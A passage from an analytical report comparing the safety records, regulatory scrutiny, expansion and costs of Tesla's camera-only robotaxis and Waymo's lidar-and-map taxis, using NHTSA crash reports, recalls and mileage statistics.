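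The 3.1 million miles may also include trips with a person in the car who could prevent a crash. Motorhead puts Tesla's fully driverless miles at nearly 2 million through September, so the fleet would have had to drive more than a million driverless miles in the next 18 days to reach 3.1 million. A fast-growing fleet could do that, but Tesla cannot offer paid driverless rides in California, so any paid trips there had such a person in the car. If only 2 million of the miles were driverless, human drivers would have had about six injury crashes over the same distance instead of nine, and the bound would be half the human rate.

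The October report is still much better evidence than Tesla's July claim of 380,000 miles with no "notable" incidents. Live in the Future calculated that human drivers would have had a 35 per cent chance of the same result, and the chance is 33 per cent using Tesla's own October estimate of the human injury rate.

According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but did not make clear whether this included supervised driving. Human drivers would have about 29 injury crashes over that distance, by Tesla's estimate. If a driverless fleet had none, that would show its injury crash rate was about a tenth of the human rate or less, but Tesla gave no crash figures with the announcement.

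### Why deaths take so many miles

Deaths are rare, so the formula gives a much higher mileage for them. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet needs to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, popularised this figure in 2016. At a more recent rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive 250 million miles. Tesla's 3.1 million robotaxi miles are about 1 per cent of either figure.

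A single death does not prove a fleet dangerous, but it increases the miles needed to demonstrate the same level of safety. A fleet needs about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

Even a very safe fleet might fail the test. If its true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, it would average 0.6 deaths per 275 million miles, and would have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one death over that distance.

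Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but it does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, which it groups with serious injuries. It says it has driven too few miles in its cities to detect a statistically significant difference. The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, because it counts deaths per mile on all roads, including motorways, whereas Waymo counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash on city streets. Many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle, so human drivers are involved in them more often per mile than the death rate suggests. A fleet could therefore show parity in fatal-crash involvement with fewer miles.

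Waymo's researchers have also simulated fatal crashes that took place between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, putting the company's software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on Waymo's simulator. The simulations also included only dangers that human drivers had created, so they could not reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

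## Government crash reports, investigations and recalls

Waymo and Tesla decide what goes into their own safety reports, but NHTSA requires them to report individual crashes and uses those reports to decide what to investigate. An investigation can lead to a recall, in which a company declares a safety defect and fixes it. Companies usually fix software defects by sending the cars an update over the internet.

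### What companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, covers crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Its rules are stricter for systems designed to drive without a human, such as Waymo's taxis and Tesla's robotaxis, than for driver assistance such as FSD (Supervised).

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
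|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Within five days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |

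Tesla must report to NHTSA when a robotaxi scrapes a pole at walking pace, but not when a customer's car does the same with FSD on.

A company must report an alleged crash or injury even if it has not verified the allegation. It can ask NHTSA to withhold three items from the public: the software version, whether the car was inside its service area, and the narrative, a short written account of what happened. The narrative matters most because the other entries rarely explain a crash.

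In early 2026 Tesla was still withholding its robotaxi crash narratives, while Waymo and Zoox often gave more detail, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Robotaxi Faces Fresh Safety Concerns After 5 New Crashes*. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxi* reported that Tesla's narratives have since become public. Crash records for customers' cars still have gaps. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found the three crashes in redacted files. If Tesla withholds the software version, a reader cannot tell whether Autopilot or FSD was on.

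In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported some crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### Why raw counts mislead

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far the cars drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may have more crashes because its cars drove many more miles. According to the Federal Register, the reports need only enough information for the agency to pick out crashes to follow up on.

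Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, against 43 robotaxi crashes for Tesla. Waymo has driven over 271 million driverless miles and Tesla nearly 2 million through September. Even if all 2,700 reports were driverless Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would be 10 per million miles, slightly below the 12 per million for Tesla's driverless cars. This calculation overstates Waymo's rate, because the 2,700 include Zoox's reports, crashes with a test driver aboard, and tiny bumps that companies no longer have to report.

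Good record-keeping can also make a carmaker look worse. Tesla's cars send it crash data automatically, but a carmaker without such a system may learn of a crash only if the owner complains.

Crash rates per mile are also hard to compare. Fortune calculated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 robotaxi miles. That is four times the rate at which Tesla says ordinary drivers have minor collisions, and about eight times NHTSA's estimate for human drivers. The multiples differ because the two human figures are based on different sets of crashes. The 14 robotaxi crashes also include a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla.

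Brad Munchen, an analyst and persistent critic of Tesla who writes the Motorhead newsletter, counted 950 airbag crashes involving driver-assistance systems in customers' Teslas from January to September 2026. His growth rates imply about 350 in the same months of 2025. Munchen argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven, but the files cannot show this. If drivers had used the systems 2.7 times as much, crashes would have risen by the same amount with no change in safety.

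### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Munchen counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 19 with a safety monitor aboard and 24 without. Electrek's separate tally of over 40 agrees, but both counts come from the same NHTSA files. The driverless crashes began in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. The fleet was also growing, so the increase does not by itself show that the cars became less safe.

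Whether 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles is a bad record depends on how serious they were. IIHS estimates that human drivers would have had about eight crashes serious enough to report to the police over that distance, so Tesla's driverless cars would match human drivers if about a third of the 24 were that serious.

IIHS kept 22 per cent of the earlier reports it sorted, and applying that share to Tesla's reports gives about five such crashes. The true share may be higher, because companies had to report smaller scrapes during the earlier period. At the rate IIHS found for Waymo, Tesla would have had two or three, though a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have five or more by chance about one time in eight. The reports are therefore consistent with Tesla's robotaxis being safer than human drivers and less safe than Waymo's, but they do not prove either.

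### The injuries that Tesla did not count

Tesla's October safety report listed no injuries in 3.1 million robotaxi miles. Munchen found three injury crashes in the NHTSA files, two with a safety monitor aboard and one without. In two of the three, including the driverless one, someone went to hospital.

The driverless case is probably the crash described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, which reproduces details from NHTSA's file. In September 2026 a Model Y with two riders drove over a pothole near roadworks in Dallas at about 29 mph. One rider "alleged they sought medical care", and the file lists the crash as a minor injury with hospitalisation.

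The reporting rules probably explain the discrepancy. Tesla had to file the rider's allegation whether or not it was true, but could still leave it out of a report that counts only confirmed injuries. Tesla might also not count hitting a pothole as a collision. Omitting the injury for either reason would not make the comparison with human drivers unfair, since few people who hurt their neck in a pothole call the police.

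The crashes with monitors are harder to explain. The 3.1 million miles may include trips with a monitor, since Munchen gives a lower figure for driverless miles. If they do, these crashes belong in the total.

The difference matters for the claim that the robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do. The robotaxis would still have a better record with three injury crashes against the nine Tesla expected of human drivers, or with one against about six over 2 million miles. But the highest injury rate consistent with the data would rise from a third of the human rate to four-fifths or slightly more.

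### Crashes with a remote driver

In five of the 43 crashes, a remote employee was driving the car. According to four of the crash narratives, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue on its own before the employee took over. The fifth narrative does not explain why the car needed help. Engadget reports that in one of the five crashes, in Austin in July 2025, a safety monitor asked for assistance, and the remote driver sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence.

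These crashes are easy to miss in the files because Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the relevant field of two of the reports. The remote operator's involvement appears only in the narratives. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a later case that Tesla formally classed as a remote-operator collision.

Tesla marked its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes. The reporting rule counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so attributing every "engaged" crash to the software blames it for some human errors.

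The data contain only crashes, so every remote takeover in them necessarily ended in a collision, a point Lambert (2026) emphasises in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*. Five crashes would be alarming in 100 takeovers but not in 50,000, and Tesla has refused to disclose the number of takeovers.

Still, Munchen found no Waymo or Zoox report that describes a person driving the car remotely when it crashed. This fits Waymo's statement that its remote staff only advise the car. It also suggests that some of Tesla's cars get stuck in places they cannot leave without a human driver. Driving by video is risky because any delay in the picture adds to the distance the car covers before the operator reacts, about 45 centimetres for every tenth of a second at 10 mph.

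### The Cybercab

Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026 in Austin. By mid-November NHTSA had eight reports of Cybercab crashes, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved human-supervised test cars with a steering wheel and pedals, in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa.

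The driverless cars were moving at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's Turkish report *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The low-speed incidents that Loynds lists differ widely in what they show about the software. Other vehicles hit two of the Cybercabs, one in a car park and one from behind in traffic. A third Cybercab drove over a pothole. A fourth crossed a pavement at 3 mph and drove off the kerb, which was plainly a driving error.

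The two accounts disagree about injuries. Loynds describes an Austin crash at 5 mph that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital. Webtekno reports that both injury crashes happened during faster test drives with a person at the wheel. If Webtekno is right, Tesla may have left them out of its "no injuries" count because they did not happen on robotaxi trips.

On the day the service began, NHTSA opened an audit that concerns Tesla's certification of the Cybercab rather than crashes or cameras. American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, many of which are written for cars with a driver and controls. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine how far Tesla's certification relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

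NHTSA is rewriting those standards for driverless cars but said the existing ones remain in force until it finishes, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said the company had been open with the agency about its plans for years. Tesla sent dozens of the cars into the city on the first day, the Associated Press reported in NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026), and NHTSA's audit covers an estimated 1,000.

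### When the cameras cannot see

The investigation most directly related to cameras concerns customers' cars. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's degradation detection system works. The software, which Tesla added when it dropped radar in 2021, is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened the case in October 2024, after four crashes in which Teslas were using FSD in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the Tesla killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) shows that the agency was already concerned that drivers might not understand what the system could do.

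By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, with one death and one injury, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. That is the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*. Electrek says the case covers 3.2 million cars. The NHTSA paper that closed the first stage lists 2.41 million, all from model years up to 2024, so the larger figure probably includes newer cars.

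In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that conditions had impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

A late warning is almost useless at high speed. A car at 65 mph travels about 44 metres while the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then needs about 60 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. To stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, the driver therefore needs a warning at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it. A two-second warning would leave only half a second to brake or steer.

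The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it to NHTSA until 27 June 2024. Tesla started work on an update to the degradation system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. The other six would probably have happened anyway.

In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. It also believes the crash count may be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for crashes with FSD on.

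NHTSA's investigation has narrowed. In 2024 the alleged defect was that FSD failed to detect or respond properly to poor visibility. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, the July 2026 letter that opened the next round, NHTSA alleges that the degradation system fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. Tesla could therefore settle the matter with better warnings, without adding a sensor. NHTSA also excludes ordinary rain and darkness, on the grounds that wipers and headlights can deal with them, so the case will not show how well cameras cope with either.

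### "Radar Saves Us"

One of the 24 requests in NHTSA's July letter concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had already given the agency. NHTSA asked for the emails, test records and technical reports behind it. The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and to the conditions in the nine crashes.

Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, and NHTSA's description supports it, but the contents are not public. Even if Electrek is right, the document might describe only a few cases, or a comparison in which radar also caused false braking. NHTSA asked for the test records, which should show how often radar helped.

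NHTSA also asked about Tesla's 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, which turned it from red to yellow and removed its chime. The change seems to weaken the warning, though false alarms could be a reason for it. Suppose glare blinds the cameras in 1 minute out of every 1,000, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those minutes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. In 10,000 minutes, it would give 9 correct warnings and about 100 false ones. With more than nine in ten warnings false, drivers would soon learn to ignore a red light and a chime.

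A quieter alert annoys drivers less but is easier to miss on the rare occasions when it is right. A less sensitive detector would similarly raise fewer false alarms but miss more real failures. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the numbers of correct, false and missed detections before and after each change. A second type of sensor, such as radar, could avoid this trade-off because it could keep tracking the car ahead in fog or dust whether or not the camera system detected its own failure.

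Another request concerns whether each of 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk implies that the system can do more than it can. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a user asked whether he could now text while FSD drove, Musk answered that it depended on the surrounding traffic. A driver who believes such statements may watch the road less.

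Tesla had to answer by 12 August 2026, and to send whatever it had by then even if NHTSA granted an extension. The maximum fine for failing to answer is $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million. Tesla can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answer confidential, so the public may never see "Radar Saves Us".

### Red lights, wrong lanes and school zones

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation of about 2.9 million cars over FSD breaking traffic laws. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and had about 80 reports by December. In six of the crashes, a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light and collided with another vehicle. Other reports described cars that crossed double yellow lines into oncoming traffic, or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road despite the signs.

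Lidar would have helped little with the red-light failures. Several happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla then took action to fix the problem. Random errors would seldom cluster in one place, so the software probably misread the junction's layout. An HD map could have prevented such errors and some of the wrong-way turns. But if a car read the light correctly and ran it anyway, the fault was in its driving decisions, and the reports do not always show whether that happened.

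Tesla had tried to fix similar behaviour in February 2023, when it recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD could go straight from a turn-only lane or pass a stop sign without stopping fully. Its robotaxis raised the same concern as soon as they launched. In June 2025, when the service had only about a dozen cars, each with a human observer, NHTSA asked Tesla for information after videos from Austin showed a robotaxi on the wrong side of the road, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025).

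In October 2026 NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, three of them from videos on social media, and no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition, so this is weaker evidence than an open defect investigation.

School zones, like San Francisco's safety zones, can be stored in a map. This would help because the lower speed limit applies only at certain times, which a sign may give in small print or show with flashing lights. This does not need centimetre accuracy, so Tesla could add school zones to its navigation data without abandoning map-free driving.

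### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has recalled its software several times, even though its cars have lidar, radar and HD maps.

| Recall | Cars | What happened | Probable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two Waymos hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, as another vehicle towed it at an odd angle | Judgment: the software mispredicted how the pickup would move |
| June 2024 | 672 | A Waymo hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley | Judgment and the map |
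| May 2025 | 1,212 | Waymos had 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Unclear: detection or judgment |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Waymos passed stopped school buses illegally | Mainly judgment |

Each Waymo recall covered nearly every car that ran the software, so the number of cars recalled grew with the fleet and does not indicate how serious the defects were.

The pole crash is the best example of the map and the software failing together. In May 2024 an empty Waymo on its way to a passenger hit a pole at 8 mph while pulling over in an alley. The poles there stood at road level, not behind a kerb. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", a measure of how bad it would be to hit an object, so it put too little weight on avoiding the pole when choosing a path. The map also lacked the hard edge of the roadway there.

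Waymo corrected both the damage score and the map. The software had scored the pole, so the sensors had evidently detected it, and more lidar would not have helped. A correct map would have kept the car away from this pole, but the error in the damage score would then have stayed hidden until the car met a similar object elsewhere.

CBS News attributes the Waymo cars' collisions with chains and gates to faulty software. Chains are hard for any sensor to detect because they are thin, but NHTSA opened its investigation partly because some of the cars hit objects that a competent driver would have seen. Waymo's map could not have shown whether the way was clear, because a gate that was open when Waymo recorded the street may be shut when the car arrives.

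The school-bus violations were a more serious failure, though no child was hurt. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a bus that had stopped to let children off. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car could not see the flashing lights or stop sign from there. If so, the Atlanta case was partly a sensing problem, but a careful driver would wait for a stopped school bus even if its lights were hidden.

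The Austin school district counted at least 19 violations in one term in which Waymo cars failed to stop for school buses, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. The repeated failures suggest that the cars could detect the buses but did not reliably apply the rule. A map is little use here because cars must stop wherever a bus lets children off. In a later case, a human remote assistant shared the blame for wrongly advising a car to pass a bus.

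NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, which would have cut its kinetic energy to about an eighth. NHTSA said the child's injuries were minor.

No sensor on the car could have seen a child hidden behind the SUV, so the open question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly past double-parked cars near a school. If it braked at 7 metres per second squared, it covered about 3.6 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph. At the same braking rate, it could have stopped from 15 mph in 3.2 metres.

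## How far each approach has spread, and what it costs

Tesla's practical argument for using only cameras and no HD maps is that it can expand faster. A car that doesn't need a city mapped in advance could in principle carry passengers there at once, and cheap sensors make it affordable to build many such cars. Tesla and Waymo both now run driverless taxis, so their launch dates, fleet sizes and mileages can be used to test this claim.

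### Waymo's expansion

Waymo took years to develop its service in its first cities. *Waymo*, an unsigned set of online notes about the company, dates its first trial passengers in Phoenix to 2017, its paid rides with safety drivers to 2018 and its first rides without them to 2020. Waymo began mapping Los Angeles with minivans in 2019 but opened the service to everyone there only in November 2024, when it covered 80 square miles, according to Fortune (2024). Mapping cannot explain most of that delay, because Waymo was still developing its driving software and replaced the minivans with a different car and new sensors along the way.

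Recent launches have been much quicker.

| City | Mapping or testing began | First public riders | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 2019 | 2024 | About five years |
| Denver | September 2025 | Start of September 2026 | 12 months |
| Tampa | November 2025 | Start of September 2026 | 9 months |

Waymo (2025) announced its arrival in Denver on 2 September 2025, and Lamba (2025) reported for Reuters on 20 November that the company would start work in Tampa within days. Both cities opened to the public at the same time as San Diego, bringing the total to 14 American cities, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*. Waymo had served only six metropolitan areas until late February, when it added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to WUSF's *Waymo robotaxis coming to Orlando. Tampa is on list for future expansion* (2026). The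 number of cities more than doubled in about six months.

When Waymo launches in a city, it first admits people from an interest list, and the wait for general access varies. Waymo says it opened to the list in Dallas and Houston in February and to everyone in August. In Tampa and San Diego, it opened to everyone on 14 October, six weeks after opening to the list (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's service areas are growing too, and covered more than 1,400 square miles in May 2026. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the expansion would take about a week and add roughly as much land as Tesla's whole Houston service area.

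Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in November 2025, according to EVMagz, and they were driving over 2 million driverless miles a week, according to The Robot Report. In March 2026 it had more than 3,700 cars and 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Wikipedia's *Waymo* article. According to Waymo's safety statistics, its cumulative driverless miles rose from about 220 million at the end of March to 271 million at the end of June, an average of 3.9 million a week. Those statistics cover five areas, so the average for all its cities was probably a little higher.

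A fleet of 3,700 cars driving 3.9 million miles a week averages about 150 miles per car per day and about eight miles per paid ride, including miles driven empty.

### What takes up the months before a launch

Lamba writes that Waymo usually starts with mapping and data collection, then moves to supervised testing, restricted public access and finally a full driverless service. In Tampa, mapping and supervised testing together took more than seven of the nine months. On 8 July 2026, Waymo (2026) said that driverless trips for employees would soon begin in Tampa, Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego.

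Waymo does not publish how long the mapping alone takes, but a rough calculation suggests that the recording is quick. If a city has 2,000 miles of streets and Waymo drives each one three times in both directions, its cars must cover 12,000 miles. Ten cars averaging 15 mph for eight hours a day would finish in ten days. Labelling takes longer. At an invented rate of ten hours of work per mile of street, 100 people would need five weeks, though Waymo could shorten that by hiring more people or automating more of the work.

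Testing probably takes even longer. Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, reported a couple of dozen Waymos in Denver in August. By the formula used earlier for Tesla's unsupervised miles, 24 cars each driving 150 miles a day would need 83 days without a given type of failure to show that it happens less than once in 100,000 miles. Waymo can also draw on simulation and its record elsewhere, so it does not have to prove everything again in each city. But the same calculation applies to a company without HD maps.

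Mapping also does not seem to have set the pace of the launches. Waymo started work in Denver 11 weeks before it started in Tampa, yet it announced driverless trips in both cities on the same day and opened both to the public together. Denver may have needed longer because of its winter. If not, a shared factor, such as a new software version or the company's own schedule, explains the matching dates better than the time each map took.

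Permits have delayed some launches. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, reported California's decision on 14 August. San Diego's first public riders followed within three weeks, so the permit was probably the last thing Waymo needed there. Sacramento was approved the same day but was not among September's 14 cities, so a permit is not always enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo has a permit to test in New York City with a human operator, but that no rules exist for a driverless service there. It also reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to paid rides in a few months, but moves much more slowly where a city or state lacks rules.

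Fleet size may now be the main limit on Waymo's growth. Waymo aims to provide 1 million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. At March's rate of about 19 rides a day per car, that would require about 7,400 cars, twice the March fleet. Electrek notes that production of Waymo's new minivan, made by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, is still unproven at that scale.

Waymo argues that maps save time overall because they speed up validation. It has an interest in defending a method it has used since 2009, and nobody outside the company can check the claim. But Waymo opened in eight cities in just over six months, so mapping does not delay it for long.

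### Tesla's expansion

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with ten Model Ys, each with an employee in the passenger seat, according to Contrary Research. It began offering rides with no employee aboard in January 2026, at first in only a few cars. The service expanded to Tampa and Orlando in July, and by mid-October it had reached seven cities in Texas, Florida and California, including Dallas and Houston.

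The Cybercab followed in Austin on 3 September and in Dallas on 19 November. Schock's *Tesla Cybercab* (2026) describes a Tesla teaser that pointed to a Miami launch on 10 December, which would be the car's first outside Texas. Kothari also attributes that date to Tesla.

Tesla's mileage has grown quickly from a small base, though the figures do not all count the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Miles so far | What the figure counts |
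|---|---|---|
| July | 380,000 | Unsupervised miles, according to Tesla |
| Early September | 1 million | Unsupervised miles, according to Tesla |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million | Fully driverless miles, by Munchen's estimate |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | Miles in Tesla's robotaxi safety report |
| 2 December | 10 million | "Autonomous" miles, according to Tesla |

Tesla's best week as of mid-October was 558,000 miles, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average in the second quarter. At that pace, the fleet would cover 1.4 million miles in 18 days. Munchen's September estimate and Tesla's October figure differ by about a million miles, so the fleet could have driven the difference without anyone aboard.

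The 10 million miles are harder to interpret because they may include supervised trips or testing before paid rides began. If the total counts the same kind of miles as the October report, the fleet drove 6.9 million miles in 45 days, or almost 1.1 million a week, nearly double its best week up to then. If the weekly miles rose steadily from 558,000, they would have needed to reach about 1.6 million by the start of December.

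TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported 420 Tesla autonomous vehicles on the Texas register in early September, 45 of them Cybercabs. For early December, Kothari gives a total of more than 1,300 vehicles, from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that compiles sightings and public data. To cover 1.6 million miles a week, 1,300 cars would each have to drive about 175 miles a day, more than Waymo's 150. A busy fleet might manage that, but some of the cars carry a human supervisor, including all those that give paid rides in California, so the 10 million miles probably include a good many supervised ones.

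Tesla seems to be adding driverless miles faster than Waymo did at the same stage. It needed nine months to reach between 2 and 3 million, whereas Waymo took about three years after its driverless launch in Phoenix to reach 7.1 million. This is a fairer comparison than Kothari's, which calls Tesla's early growth substantially faster because Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. Waymo drove those miles in a research programme with test drivers aboard. Tesla started five years later, with better chips and AI methods, in states that had already accepted driverless taxis, so the difference in sensors and maps may have little to do with its faster growth.

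Confidence in the software has been the main limit on Tesla's robotaxi service, which is still much smaller than Waymo's. Tesla kept employees in all its robotaxis for the first seven months, then removed them gradually. Maps and vehicle supply don't explain the difference in size. Tesla doesn't need to make HD maps, and it delivered about 1.6 million cars in 2025, so its factories could build 1,300 in less than a day.

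Regulation also affects how far each company has spread. Kothari notes that the vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. Waymo's newest markets are also mostly in the South, but Waymo has the California permits for paid driverless rides that Tesla still lacks.

Tesla's approach has spread furthest in customers' cars, although Musk has claimed victory in Austin. Customers can use FSD (Supervised) even on roads that no robotaxi company would find worth mapping. Relying on cameras without maps therefore does speed up expansion for a product with a human driver. For driverless taxis, the evidence so far is against that claim, because proving that a car is safe without a driver takes longer than mapping the city.

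### What sensors, maps and cars cost

Most of the published cost figures come from people with something to sell or invest in.

| Item | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping a city | Several million dollars | An estimate quoted by Contrary Research, part of a venture-capital firm |
| Sensors on Waymo's fifth-generation car | $12,700 | A 2024 outside estimate, quoted by Contrary Research |
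| Sensors on a Tesla | $400 | The same estimate |
| One lidar for a private car | $200 to $500 | Prices of the makers Hesai and Luminar in 2025 |
| Cybercab | $29,990, plus $299 a month | Tesla's selling price, November 2026 |

The lidar prices are for units made for private cars. Waymo's units need a longer range and a wider view, so they probably cost more. But prices have fallen sharply since the early 2010s, when Musk first called lidar too expensive. One unit cost about $75,000 then, and by 2025 a carmaker could buy one for less than 1 per cent of that. Sellers have reason to quote low prices, and Luminar's $500 may not have covered its costs, since it filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025. Stronger evidence that prices have fallen is that Mobileye stopped developing its own lidar in late 2024, partly because other companies' units had become cheaper faster than it expected,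 according to Contrary Research.

The $12,700 estimate is for Waymo's fifth-generation sensors. The sixth generation has fewer cameras and lidars, and Waymo has said that it costs less but has not said by how much.

How much the difference matters depends on how far the car drives. A taxi that covers 150 miles a day for five years drives about 274,000 miles, while a private car might drive 60,000 in the same time.

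| Extra cost | Per car | Per mile, taxi | Per mile, private car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fifth-generation sensors instead of Tesla's | $12,300 | 4.5 cents | 20.5 cents |
| One lidar at $500 | $500 | 0.2 cents | 0.8 cents |
| HD map costing $5 million, shared by 200 taxis | $25,000 | 9.1 cents | – |

At eight miles per paid ride, the sensors add about 36 cents to the cost of a Waymo trip, and the map adds about 73 cents if 200 taxis share it. Waymo had roughly that many taxis in Phoenix in late 2024, according to Fortune. With 1,000 taxis, the map would add less than 15 cents. These estimates leave out map updates, but Waymo's taxis collect most of the data for those while carrying passengers.

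If a safety monitor in the car earned $20 an hour and the car covered 150 miles in 15 hours, the wage alone would come to $2 a mile, about 15 times the cost of the sensors and the map together. Lidar and a map therefore save a company money if they let it remove the monitor sooner, and are a wasted expense if it could have done so without them, so a taxi operator's choice depends mostly on safety.

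Mapping costs are also small next to the money Waymo has raised. Claims Journal reports that the company raised $16 billion in February 2026 and planned new tests or services in 20 cities during the year. Mapping 20 cities at $5 million each would cost $100 million, less than 1 per cent of that sum. The cost would matter more in rural areas, where a mile of road may carry only a few trips a day.

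Tesla's advantage is clearer in the price of the whole car. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*, reports that Tesla has begun selling the Cybercab to selected customers and that Musk thinks the monthly fee is too high. Five years of ownership would cost $47,930, or about 17 cents a mile if the car is driven as much as a taxi, before electricity, cleaning, insurance and repairs. But the price may not reflect the cost of production, since Tesla has a reason to set it low while it tries to build a market. The buyer's income also depends on how many cities allow the car to operate.

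### Companies that separate maps from lidar

Chinese carmakers provide better evidence than Tesla and Waymo do about lidar and HD maps as separate choices, because many dropped the maps before deciding what to do about lidar.

In mid-2023, XPeng's city driver assistance relied on HD maps and worked in only a handful of cities. XPeng then released a version that did not need them, and by the start of 2024 the feature covered 243 cities. Huawei introduced a system without HD maps in April 2023, and Li Auto sent one to its customers in July 2024. Musk's complaint that HD maps confine a car to surveyed streets was correct for these products, but the companies solved the problem without giving up lidar.

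Unlike Waymo's cars, these are driver-assistance systems, so a carmaker can switch them on in 200 new cities without first proving that they are safe without a human driver. The driver handles the software's mistakes, and the carmaker has no long period of driverless testing in which to make a map.

XPeng went further in late 2024, when it began to sell new models without lidar. The decision did not hurt its sales, and deliveries more than doubled in 2025 to about 429,000 cars. But sales are weak evidence of how well a car drives, because buyers choose cars for many reasons. In Dongchedi's highway test, which is a rough check on driving, the best XPeng did as well as the best cars from Huawei's partner brands and Li Auto.

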